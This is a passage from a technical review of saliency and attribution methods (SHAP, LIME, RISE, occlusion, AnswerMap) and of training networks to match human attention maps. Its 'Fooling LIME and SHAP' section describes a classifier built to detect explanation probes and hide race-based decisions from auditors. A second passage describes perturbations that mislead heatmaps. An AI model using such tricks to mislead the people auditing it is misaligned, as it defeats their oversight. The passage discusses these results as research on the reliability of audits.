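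φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of parts, and the sum covers every set S of parts other than i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods of this additive kind, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The contributions add up to the model's output minus a starting value. A missing part of the input contributes nothing. If the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination with other parts, that part's contribution does not fall.

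The proof assumes that f(S) is defined, but models rarely have a defined output for part of an input. SHAP uses the average output over possible values of the missing parts. Practical versions usually draw those values independently of the parts that are present, which can produce inputs that never occur, such as a five-year-old with a driving licence.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every combination of parts, which means 1,024 combinations for 10 parts and about 18 billion billion for the 64 cells of an 8 by 8 grid. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, samples combinations and fits a weighted sum as LIME does. It gives the most weight to combinations with nearly all or nearly none of the parts, because this weighting makes the fit yield Shapley values.

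### RISE

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, dims the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, counting each one in proportion to the output it produced. For pixel λ,

score(λ) = Σ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ) / (N × average mask value)

where x ⊙ Mᵢ is the image dimmed by mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is between 0 (black) and 1 (fully visible), and N is the number of masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a comparison of methods of this type, shows that the score is essentially the average output over the masks that keep the pixel.

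RISE makes each mask by randomly switching the cells of a small grid on or off, smoothly enlarging the grid to the size of the image, and shifting it by a random amount. Switching single pixels would create too many possible masks to sample, and scattered pixel changes can change a network's output sharply for no good reason. When a CNN reported a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep, the *RISE* map for "cow" covered the black sheep.

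### Calls per map and closed models

A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. According to *AnswerMap* (2026), which proposes a method for VLMs that needs less computation, occlusion on an 8 by 8 grid takes 65 model calls and RISE takes 4,000 to 8,000. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME with 5,000 samples to explain a prediction by a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. LIME took about ten minutes to explain each prediction of a large image network.

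For many commercial models, no method that takes less computation is available. A company that sells access over the internet typically returns the model's answer but keeps the parameters private, so customers cannot compute gradients or read attention weights. Their only way to map which parts of the input affect the answer is to change the input and observe the result.

Even this requires a number that can rise and fall, such as the probability of the answer. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) left proprietary models out of its benchmark of VLM explanations because their interfaces hide these numbers, which the explanation methods need. A customer could estimate the probability by repeating each question and counting the answers, but with 20 repeats, occlusion would need 1,300 calls instead of 65.

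### A picture with two sufficient cues

Suppose a model outputs 1 if a picture shows a duck's bill or webbed feet, and 0 otherwise. One picture shows both, along with some sky that doesn't affect the output.

| Method | What the score measures | Bill | Feet | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Fall in output when only this part is missing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | Average change when this part arrives, over all orders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
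| RISE | Average output when this part is visible and each other part has an even chance | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| LIME | Coefficient in a weighted sum fitted near the picture | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 |

Occlusion gives the bill and the feet a score of 0 each, because covering one leaves the other visible and the output doesn't change. SHAP gives each 0.5, because each comes before the other in half of the orders, and whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1. RISE gives the sky 0.75 because at least one of the two cues is visible in three cases out of four. LIME's coefficients for the bill and feet depend on σ. They are 0.5 if all copies count equally, and approach 0 if only copies with a single part missing count.

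The occlusion map is correctly blank because neither part is necessary, and the SHAP map correctly divides the credit for the answer. But the maps match human attention to different degrees. If a person marks the bill and feet equally, the SHAP map scores a perfect 1 on histogram intersection. The RISE map, scaled to a total of 1, scores 0.73 because part of it falls on the sky. The occlusion map can't be scaled because it is blank. The model, the picture and the person are the same each time, so these differences can't show whether the model uses evidence as people do.

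Now suppose the model needs both the bill and the feet. Occlusion gives each a score of 1, but SHAP still gives each 0.5. A SHAP map therefore can't show whether the model requires both cues or just one of them. A measure of interaction can:

f(both) − f(bill alone) − f(feet alone) + f(neither)

This is −1 for the model that accepts either cue and +1 for the model that needs both.

Ky and colleagues apply the same formula to VLMs, replacing the bill and the feet with parts of the picture and words of the prompt. They show why it matters with the question "Is there a tennis racket?", using the box people drew around the racket as the explanation. Covering the box hardly lowered the model's confidence, because the text gave the model enough information to answer. A deletion test would therefore give a bad score to a map that marks the right place. They ranked explanation methods by deleting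 and restoring parts of the image, then ranked them again by doing the same with words. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.06. They did not include LIME, SHAP or RISE, but the problem lies in the test and would affect those methods too.

### Performance on deletion tests

RISE also introduced a widely used deletion test, a form of erasure that plots the class probability as pixels are removed and measures the area under the curve. A lower area is better. The test was designed to need no human data, because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road.

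RISE did well on this test in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained four networks to recognise defect patterns on silicon wafers, then compared RISE with a method suited to each network's architecture. Attention rollout scored 0.211 on a ViT. Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on two CNNs and a Swin transformer, which keeps a spatial grid of features. RISE scored lower, at about 0.1 on all four networks.

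This is good evidence that the explanation methods caused much of the gap between the architectures. It is weaker evidence that RISE is more faithful in general, because RISE builds its maps by darkening pixels to zero and the test removed pixels the same way. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, the order of the architectures reversed. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies only to a particular combination of model, explanation method and way of removing pixels.

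Any method of removing pixels can itself affect a classifier's prediction. The classifier may label an oval region revealed on a plain background as a balloon, while a small blurred region may leave enough detail for it to infer the rest. In text, deleting words can produce sentences unlike anything in the training data.

Tests of explanation methods for language models can also favour a method because it gives higher saliency scores overall. One type of test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. If a method's scores average 0.8, the test keeps about 80% of the text, compared with about 30% for a method that averages 0.3. The first method may then look better only because the model received more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects for this by raising each method's scores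 to a power chosen so that the expected share of words kept is the same for all methods.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test that requires no decision about missing pixels. They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random values, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change in both cases.

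When the network's upper layers were randomized, making its predictions worthless, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed much the same. The guided backpropagation maps looked convincing because they traced the edges in the picture, which are there whatever the network has learned.

All the methods in that study used the network's internals. A method that uses only the network's outputs is better protected against this failure, since its scores have to change when the outputs do. It can still be misleading, because LIME draws its superpixels from the image alone, and their outlines can make a map of a random network look sensible. Sampling adds another problem, since two runs of LIME or RISE on the same prediction can give different maps if they use too few samples.

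### Disagreement between methods

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME with four methods that use a network's internals: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on the real input with those on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. The study used two kinds of text classifier and 500 texts from each of five datasets.

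The average Kendall's tau between methods was 0.27. It was 0.43 for an LSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. On film reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients had a tau of 0.65 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. Even between the two approximations of SHAP, the average tau was only 0.28.

Low agreement between methods does not show that any of them is wrong, or which one. In the two-cue example, four maps differed although all were correct. Neely and colleagues therefore argue against judging a method by its correlation with another, as Jain and Wallace had done for attention weights. Testing a method requires independent knowledge of what the output depends on. Neely and colleagues cite such a test by Camburu and colleagues (2019), in which LIME and SHAP tended to rank a word that had contributed nothing as the most important.

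### Classifiers and images that mislead the explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the unnatural inputs that both methods create. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME or SHAP would produce, then built a classifier around it. The classifier based its decisions on a sensitive attribute such as race for records the detector classified as real, and on a harmless feature for those it classified as altered copies.

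They tested this on records about criminal reoffending, crime in different communities, and credit. The classifier discriminated on real records, but LIME mostly ranked the harmless feature first. SHAP was harder to fool, but it also often failed to rank the sensitive attribute first. An auditor who relied on either method could have approved a classifier that based its decisions on race.

This matters most for closed models, where the auditor cannot inspect the model any other way and the seller may have a reason to hide something. Filling in missing parts with realistic content should make such a detector harder to build, but requires a second model to generate the content.

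An attacker can also alter the image instead of the model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, did this to models based on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Changes too small for people to notice moved the heatmap to irrelevant parts of the picture without changing the prediction. The attack worked against several explanation methods. Ordinary attacks, which aim to change the prediction, did not move the heatmaps this way even when they altered the image much more.

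### What Shapley values cannot reveal

Someone reading a SHAP map may want to know how a small change in a feature would affect the model's prediction. For example, a person refused a loan may ask whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing on such questions.

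The theorem assumes that the explanation method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. It also assumes that the set of models is varied enough to include some that behave differently near the input but have the same scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

A model with one input shows how completeness alone can cause the problem. Suppose the baseline input is 0 and the actual input is 5. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between them. Another's rises from 0 to 2 at an input of 4, then falls to 1 at 5. Completeness requires a score of 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. Yet if these trends continue, a small increase in the input would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The score correctly gives the difference from the baseline but doesn't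 show whether the output is rising or falling at the actual input.

The result is about the worst case, so some SHAP maps may still be useful. If a user knows the model is nearly a weighted sum, the score indicates the direction. The theorem also doesn't cover occlusion, LIME or RISE, whose scores need not add up to the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. To learn whether a higher income would help, a user can raise the income and see how the output changes. This requires more calls to the model, but it answers the user's question.

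### A password in a long text

Researchers can write a prompt for a language model so that they know what the answer depends on. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing an invented password in a long irrelevant text, asked for the password at the end and checked that the model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered correctly. They then measured each method's hit ratio, the share of the total saliency that fell on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the question. The methods included one based on Shapley values and others that use gradients or attention.

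Even in the shortest prompts, every method put more than half of the saliency on the irrelevant text. Results worsened sharply beyond about 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods performed about as well as giving every token the same score. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, over 90% of the saliency could fall on irrelevant text, much of it on punctuation and common words such as "the".

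The hit ratio makes results on long prompts look especially bad because it adds up many small errors. If 50 relevant tokens score 1 each and 4,000 irrelevant ones score 0.02 each, the totals are 50 and 80, and the hit ratio is only 38%. A reader of the heatmap would still see the password stand out. But this effect doesn't account for the methods that did no better than giving every token the same score.

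Zhang and colleagues improved the hit ratio by 10 to 30% with a method that adjusts how much attention each token receives and finds the smallest adjustment that makes the answer more likely. This method was the more accurate one in this test, but it requires access to the attention layers, so users of a closed model cannot run it.

### AnswerMap

AnswerMap is a recent attempt to get useful maps from closed VLMs at low cost. It cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip on its own, asks whether the strip contains the target, and records the probability of "yes". Each cell's score is the probability for its row multiplied by the probability for its column, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72. The whole map takes 16 calls, and the method worked through the commercial interface of a GPT-6 model that supplied the probabilities.

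Each strip appears alone, so a second cue elsewhere in the picture can't mask the effect of the first. In the two-cue example, a strip with just the bill would get a "yes". Unlike occlusion, which tests whether a part is necessary, AnswerMap tests whether it is sufficient.

One evaluation asked an open model, Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, to point at an object and checked whether the map was high at that spot. The map ranked the spot above a random cell 82% of the time, compared with 65% for occlusion, 38% for the model's best attention layer, and 50% for chance. These scores measure agreement with the model's own pointing, not with people. They also don't show that the model's answer depended on that spot, since a model can point correctly at something it didn't use.

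The deletion test gives more direct evidence about that. Covering the eight highest-scoring cells in AnswerMap's map changed 53.4% of the model's correct answers to questions about text in pictures, compared with 48.8% for occlusion's map, 18.8% for attention and 8.2% for random cells. On three other models, AnswerMap led occlusion by less than one percentage point, so its main advantage over occlusion on this test is that it needs a quarter as many calls to the model.

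Multiplying rows by columns also creates false highlights. If a picture contains one truck at the top left and another at the bottom right, the map also highlights the top right and bottom left, because those cells share a row with one truck and a column with the other.

Comparing AnswerMap with human attention would need particular care. AnswerMap prompts the model to locate a named object, which is nearly the same task as an annotator drawing a box around it. The model and the annotator should therefore agree whenever the model can recognise the object, even if its original answer came from the wording of the question.

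## Can any network be trained to match human attention maps?

Covering parts of an input shows what a model depends on but leaves the model unchanged. A developer who wants the model's saliency maps to match human attention maps can train it on those maps as well as on the correct answers. The usual objective is

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The prediction loss penalises wrong answers. The explanation loss penalises the difference between the model's saliency map and the human map for the same input, and λ (lambda) sets how much that difference counts. If λ is 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is too large, the model can learn to match the human maps but still give wrong answers.

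In principle, any differentiable network can be trained to match human attention maps if the developer can change its parameters. Results so far suggest that the kind of saliency map used in the loss and the choice of layers to train matter at least as much as the architecture.

### What the loss requires

To lower a loss, training calculates how the loss changes with each parameter. Each value in a pixel-gradient map is already a derivative, the rate at which the class score changes with a pixel. Training on such a map therefore needs second derivatives, the rates at which those values change with the parameters.

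In a model with one pixel x, one parameter w and the score (wx)², the saliency map is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel, 2w²x. If x is 1 and w is 3, the map's value is 18. The derivative of that value with respect to w is 4wx, or 12, so lowering w by 0.1 lowers the map's value by about 1.2. In a real network, software computes these derivatives by running a second backward pass through the first, which takes extra time and memory.

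Some explanation losses need only ordinary gradients, such as those on attention weights or on outputs for masked inputs, because the network computes these values in a forward pass. But every explanation loss works by changing the network's parameters, so customers of a closed model cannot use one.

### Penalising the wrong evidence

Drucker and Le Cun penalised all of a network's input gradients in 1992 to help it generalise. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, applied the penalty only to parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant:

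explanation loss = Σ A(d) × [ ∂/∂x(d) Σ log p(k) ]²

The outer sum runs over the parts d of the input, such as pixels, and A(d) is 1 for irrelevant parts and 0 for the rest. The inner sum runs over the classes k, and p(k) is the model's probability for class k. Ross and colleagues shrank gradients on irrelevant parts instead of enlarging them on relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant part should be, and it should often be small when the model is far from changing its answer.

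Developers normally choose a setting like λ by checking accuracy on held-out data. That fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because a model that uses the shortcut will still score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the two losses are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a λ of 1,000.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images, and a small network got only 55% of the test digits right. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network got 96% right, as it did on digits without squares. In a second experiment, two different rules both gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. Penalising its reliance on that rule's pixels made it switch to the other.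 The switch required marking about 5% of the training images, or just 50 images if every training batch included some of them.

A model can rely on a region of an image even when the gradient there is small. Gradients can fall to zero when the input is far from the point where the model would change its answer, even if removing the whole region would change that answer.

### HINT

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often rely on the wording of the question, for example by calling bananas yellow however ripe they are. The human maps, which covered about 6% of the dataset, came from people who had sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question.

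The model divides the picture into regions that are likely to contain objects. HINT gives each region a human score, based on how densely the human map covers it compared with the rest of the picture. The region's network score is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The two scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only the rankings. For every pair of regions that the two scores rank in opposite orders, the loss grows by the difference between the regions' network scores. If people rank the bananas above the market stall, but the network scores are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.7 for the stall, the loss grows by 0.5.

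One test used questions whose usual answers differ between training and test data. The answer to "What sport" questions might usually be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on this test and from 62.9% to 63.4% on an ordinary one. The rank correlation between the model's maps and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, so agreement remained low. Selvaraju and colleagues did not repeat the training with mismatched human maps, which would have shown whether the accuracy gain depended on the maps' content.

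They also applied the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights, but accuracy on the first test was 39.4%, no better than without human maps. They attribute this to the layers after the attention step, which can ignore whatever it selects. When they masked regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores and only 0.10 with the attention weights. Training a map that has little to do with the answer makes the map look more human but barely changes the answer.

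### The neural harmonizer

The best-known method of this kind for image classifiers is the neural harmonizer. Fel and colleagues designed it to meet two requirements. It had to work with any fully differentiable architecture, and it had to leave the network at least as accurate as ordinary training would. It trains on ClickMe maps and prepares each pair of maps in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels. Another differentiable explanation method could take its place, but this one runs on every network without special settings.
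2. Turn the gradient map and the human map into Gaussian pyramids by blurring and shrinking each map repeatedly, which gives a series of versions from fine to coarse.
3. Standardise every version by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the overall size of the gradients has no effect.
4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas of above-average importance.

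The full loss is

L = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g(f, x)))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺ ‖ + prediction loss + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here g(f, x) is the gradient map of network f for image x, φ is the human map, and Pᵢ is level i of the pyramid. The function z standardises a map, and the plus sign keeps its positive part. The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. The last term is a common penalty on large parameters θ.

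Unlike a pixel-by-pixel comparison, the pyramid penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. Suppose a human map has four cells with the values 0, 0, 2 and 6. The table shows the penalty for two gradient maps, with averages of neighbouring cells in place of a Gaussian blur.

| Gradient map | Penalty at full resolution | Penalty at half resolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.6, 0.2 | 2.31 | 0 | 2.31 |
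| 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 3.72 |

At full resolution, a map that peaks right beside the human peak is as wrong as one that peaks at the far end. The coarser level distinguishes them, so training can first move the peak to the right area and then to the right spot.

Standardising makes the loss stable, but it also allows the explanation loss to reach zero while much of the gradient is still on the background. For a photograph in which a bird fills 20% of the picture, suppose the human map is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and a network's gradient is 2 at every bird pixel and 0.9 at every other pixel. After standardisation the two maps are identical, so the explanation loss is zero, even though the background accounts for 64% of the total gradient.

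### Results of harmonizing

Fel and colleagues trained three CNNs (VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0) and a ViT with the harmonizer. They used all the ImageNet training images but applied the explanation loss only to the roughly 15% that had ClickMe maps. The ViT's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, compared with 38% for the best of the 84 networks in their survey. Its accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0's agreement rose a great deal but its accuracy rose very little.

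These agreement scores use the same kinds of gradient map and click map as the training did, though on different images. Harmonized networks also did better on the Clicktionary maps, which are a more independent check. Part of the ViT's 4% gain in accuracy may come from the training schedule. Fel and colleagues confirmed that VGG16 and ResNet50 reached their published accuracy under the same schedule without the harmonizer, but they report no such check for the ViT.

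The harmonized networks, especially the ViT, also became more like people in the timed test with animals, even though the loss has no term for how a network combines features. But the harmonizer trains networks to respond to the kind of feature that this test uncovers first, so a harmonized network could match people better even if it combined features the same way as before.

### Later tests of harmonized networks

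In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) harmonized six networks, including newer CNNs and transformers, and tested how well they predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two monkeys. In all three sets of recordings, the harmonized networks predicted this activity significantly better than the best of 135 other networks. The recordings also showed which parts of a picture activated the neurons. A harmonized transformer generally predicted these parts, while the best-fitting units of ordinary networks often responded to the background.

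Linsley and colleagues conclude that training methods and data are a bigger obstacle to modelling the visual cortex than architecture. But the recordings may favour harmonized networks simply because the recorded patches of cortex were chosen for their response to faces, and ClickMe players mostly marked the faces of animals. The neurons also responded to other objects, but each monkey saw only 14 images.

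A separate group, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), found less benefit in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. They had people learn a hidden rule from examples. In one task, 91 participants sorted pictures of gifts between two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes, such as one that liked metallic gifts and one that liked non-metallic gifts. In another, 82 participants chose the more rewarding of two pictures. The researchers trained simple linear models on the internal representations of 86 networks, using the same sequence of examples the participants saw, and tested how well these models predicted people's choices.

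Harmonized networks learned the tasks more accurately on average than their ordinary counterparts, but did not consistently predict people's choices better. Two other methods of making representations more human-like also failed to improve these predictions consistently. The networks that predicted choices best had learned from pictures paired with text. Training on location is plausibly limited in this way because a click map shows where the kettle is, but not that kettles are metallic.

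### Training only the attention layers

In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) took a more limited approach, tuning only the attention layers of a trained ViT, about a third of its parameters, and freezing the rest. The human maps were SALICON's mouse-based maps for 10,000 pictures, and the saliency map was attention rollout. The loss gave equal weight to the divergence between the rollout map and the human map, and to the difference between the network's final internal summary of the picture and that of an unmodified copy. The second term replaced a prediction loss, so the tuning used no class labels.

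Agreement with the human maps rose on all five measures that Knights used. Accuracy did not measurably change on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on corrupted versions of them, or on pictures of objects in unusual positions. For the ordinary pictures, the results were 222 times as likely if accuracy had stayed the same as if it had changed.

Knights also tuned a control network on the same human maps, shuffled so that each picture was paired with another picture's map. The network tuned on correctly paired maps agreed with people better than the control on every measure, so the pairing mattered. People gave living things more attention than other objects, by a margin of 0.077 on Knights' density scale. The margin was 0.021 for the original ViT, 0.025 for the control and 0.029 for the tuned network. Half of the small shift from the original to the tuned network therefore occurred even with the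 wrong maps, perhaps because human maps tend to favour the centre whatever the picture. The change was clearer for object size, where the original network slightly favoured large objects and the tuned one slightly favoured small ones, as people do.

### Why the same procedure failed on a CNN

Knights then repeated the procedure on ResNet-50, with very different results. Pearson correlation with the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes the difference to architecture, because a ViT has separate attention parameters that can change without disturbing what the network has learned about objects, and a CNN has no such parameters. But the two experiments also differed in several other ways.

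| | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
| Layers trained | Attention parameters in all 12 layers | The entire last convolutional block |
| Weight of the explanation loss (λ) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

The choice of layers alone could account for much of the damage. Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the feature maps of the last block, which the classifier also uses to make its decision. Training that block to move the heatmap therefore directly changes the evidence for every class.

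The optimisation itself also seems to have gone wrong. Before tuning, ResNet-50 was identical to the copy it had to match, so the matching part of the loss was zero. Its divergence from the human maps was 0.90, which contributes 0.009 to the loss at a λ of 0.01. After tuning, the divergence was 1.86, which contributes about 0.019, and the matching part could not have fallen below zero. If the reported divergence is the same quantity as the one in the loss, the network ended with a higher total loss than it started with. A trade-off between accuracy and agreement with the human maps would not explain this, because agreement got worse.

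Other experiments show that CNNs can learn from human maps. The harmonizer worked on three CNNs, using pixel gradients and training all layers. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, succeeded with Grad-CAM, which had failed for Knights. They trained a DenseNet-121, another CNN, to detect seven diseases in chest X-rays, and penalised Grad-CAM maps that fell outside boxes drawn by radiologists. Across 224 models with different losses and weights, the penalty generally improved agreement with the boxes at comparable accuracy. Agreement was better when the loss used Grad-CAM maps computed from the raw class scores rather than from the probabilities. Faruqui and Dubey also trained every layer, not just the last block.

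Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the reverse of Knights' pattern in *Where Not to Learn*, where they tested two older explanation losses on a set of ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-101, these losses raised accuracy from 70.3% to about 72.7%. With a corresponding gradient-based map on a ViT, they cut accuracy from 79.1% to between 70% and 71%. So neither family of networks is generally unsuited to this training. Isolating the effect of architecture would require training both families with the same map, such as pixel gradients, and letting all their layers change.

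Knights' results also don't establish that the tuned ViT relies on the regions its new map highlights. Knights measured agreement, viewing preferences and accuracy, but did not mask the highlighted regions to see whether the answers changed. Stable accuracy cannot replace that test, because the loss directly rewarded the network for keeping its final summary the same while its attention map changed. Pruthi and colleagues showed that text models can meet a similar pair of demands with attention maps that hide which inputs they use. Nothing suggests that the ViT did this, but its attention map could have become more human without any change in what it bases its answers on. Masking the same regions before and after tuning, with random masks for comparison, would help settle this.

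### Training without human maps

Human attention maps exist for few datasets, and collecting them is slow. Ross and colleagues proposed a method that does not need them. After ordinary training, their program marks the parts of each input with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains a new model that has to rely on something else. It repeats this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose among several accurate models by looking at what each one uses, which takes one judgement per model instead of one per image. On the digits with grey squares, the second model reached the accuracy expected without the squares.

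A program can also draw the maps. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a large network that produces masks outlining the objects in any picture, but these masks have no connection to the classifier's task. In a photograph of dogs, SAM may outline mainly the surroundings. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such masks can do more harm than good and propose learning the masks instead.

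Their method, ALIGN, trains a classifier and a small second network, the masker, in turn. The masker gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. While the classifier stays fixed, the masker learns to maximise the difference

f(x ⊙ M) − f(x ⊙ (1 − M))

where M is the mask, ⊙ multiplies the image by it pixel by pixel, and f is the classifier's probability for the correct class. If the classifier is 90% sure from the kept part and 20% sure from the rest, the difference is 0.7. Two further penalties keep the mask small and smooth. Then the masker stays fixed, and the classifier learns to predict the class and to match its Grad-CAM map to the mask. ALIGN also blends pairs of images from the same class and trains the classifier so that the map of the blend resembles a blend of the two maps. The classifier trains alone at first, since early masks would be unreliable.

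Hong and colleagues compared sources of masks on four collections of photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Source of the masks | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness of each pixel | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| ALIGN's masker | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

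Hong and colleagues write that SAM masks gave better results than training without an explanation loss, but accuracy was lower with SAM masks on all four collections. SAM masks also did worse than masks that copied each pixel's brightness. On VOC2007, the brightness masks did as well as ALIGN's. An explanation loss can therefore raise accuracy even when its maps contain no information about which object is in the picture. But most of the differences are small, and the table does not report variation between training runs.

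The same paper gives a theoretical argument that masks can harm a classifier in two ways. If a mask includes background, the classifier can keep using the background and will make more errors when backgrounds change. If a mask leaves out informative parts of the object, a classifier confined to the mask cannot beat one that uses the whole object, and will usually do worse. The proofs assume that the classifier uses only the masked region, which matching a Grad-CAM map to the mask encourages but does not ensure.

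ALIGN's masks are also not human attention maps. The masker learns which pixels preserve the classifier's prediction, so if the classifier uses water to recognise ducks, a mask of the water satisfies the objective. Four volunteers compared the masks with SAM's and preferred ALIGN's somewhat more often, by about 1.3 to 1 on the collections where it did best. This is evidence only that ALIGN's masks are more plausible than SAM's. When Hong and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 pairings, but in one pairing it was 17 percentage points less accurate than the best method.

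### Losses computed from parts of the input

The method of Chen and colleagues still needs human outlines or boxes, but replaces the gradient map with the model's behaviour on masked images. It divides an image into 50 regions and searches for the few that matter most. The value of a set of regions S is

F(S) = p(only S visible) + 1 − p(S hidden)

where p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose the water in a duck photograph gives a probability of 0.7 on its own, and the probability is 0.4 when the water is hidden. The water's value is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. The search picks the region with the highest value, then the region that adds most to it, and so on for up to ten regions.

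The human outline serves only as a limit. If the first region lies outside it, as the water does, the loss includes the region's whole value, 1.3. If a later region also lies outside, the loss includes the amount it adds, such as 0.2 when reeds raise the value from 1.3 to 1.5. Regions inside the outline add nothing to the loss, so the model can use any part of the duck. This constrains the model less than forcing the map to zero everywhere outside the outline.

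Training treats the chosen regions as fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower these values. It needs only first derivatives, and the same loss works on CNNs, transformers and models that produce text. Because the loss depends on how the model behaves when regions are removed, the map is less likely than with a gradient penalty to change while the behaviour stays the same. But the search is slow. A simple version would evaluate up to 455 sets per image, with two model calls for each. Chen and colleagues use faster variants, apply the loss only at every tenth training step for classifiers, and skip images for which the model's prediction is wrong or has low confidence.

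They also tried the method on an agent that operates phone apps by clicking. The share of successful clicks rose from 84.6% with ordinary training to 89.2% with the method. This was a single training run, and all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/65, so the gain may be only three more successful clicks.

As a control for classifiers, Chen and colleagues gave the same outlines to two methods that have no explanation loss and only alter the training images. One randomly removes the background, and the other replaces it with the background of another picture. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. CLIP is the model that matches pictures with captions, here trained further as a classifier.

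| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | Background removed | Background replaced | Subset-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

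The subset-based loss was the only method that beat ordinary training in all six rows. But its gains in accuracy did not track its gains in agreement. On Saliency-Bench, CLIP and the ViT each became about four points more accurate, while the share of images whose most important region overlapped the outlined object rose by less than two points, which is within the variation between runs. Only ResNet-101 improved clearly on both, with overlap rising from 45% to 56%. In three of the six rows, altering the background gave higher accuracy than the subset-based loss.

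## Can human attention guide training without an explanation loss?

Experiments with altered backgrounds by Chen, Sun and colleagues showed that human maps can guide a model even if training never uses a saliency map. Researchers can use these maps to choose which parts of an image the model sees, which images it should represent similarly, or which pixels an adversary may change.

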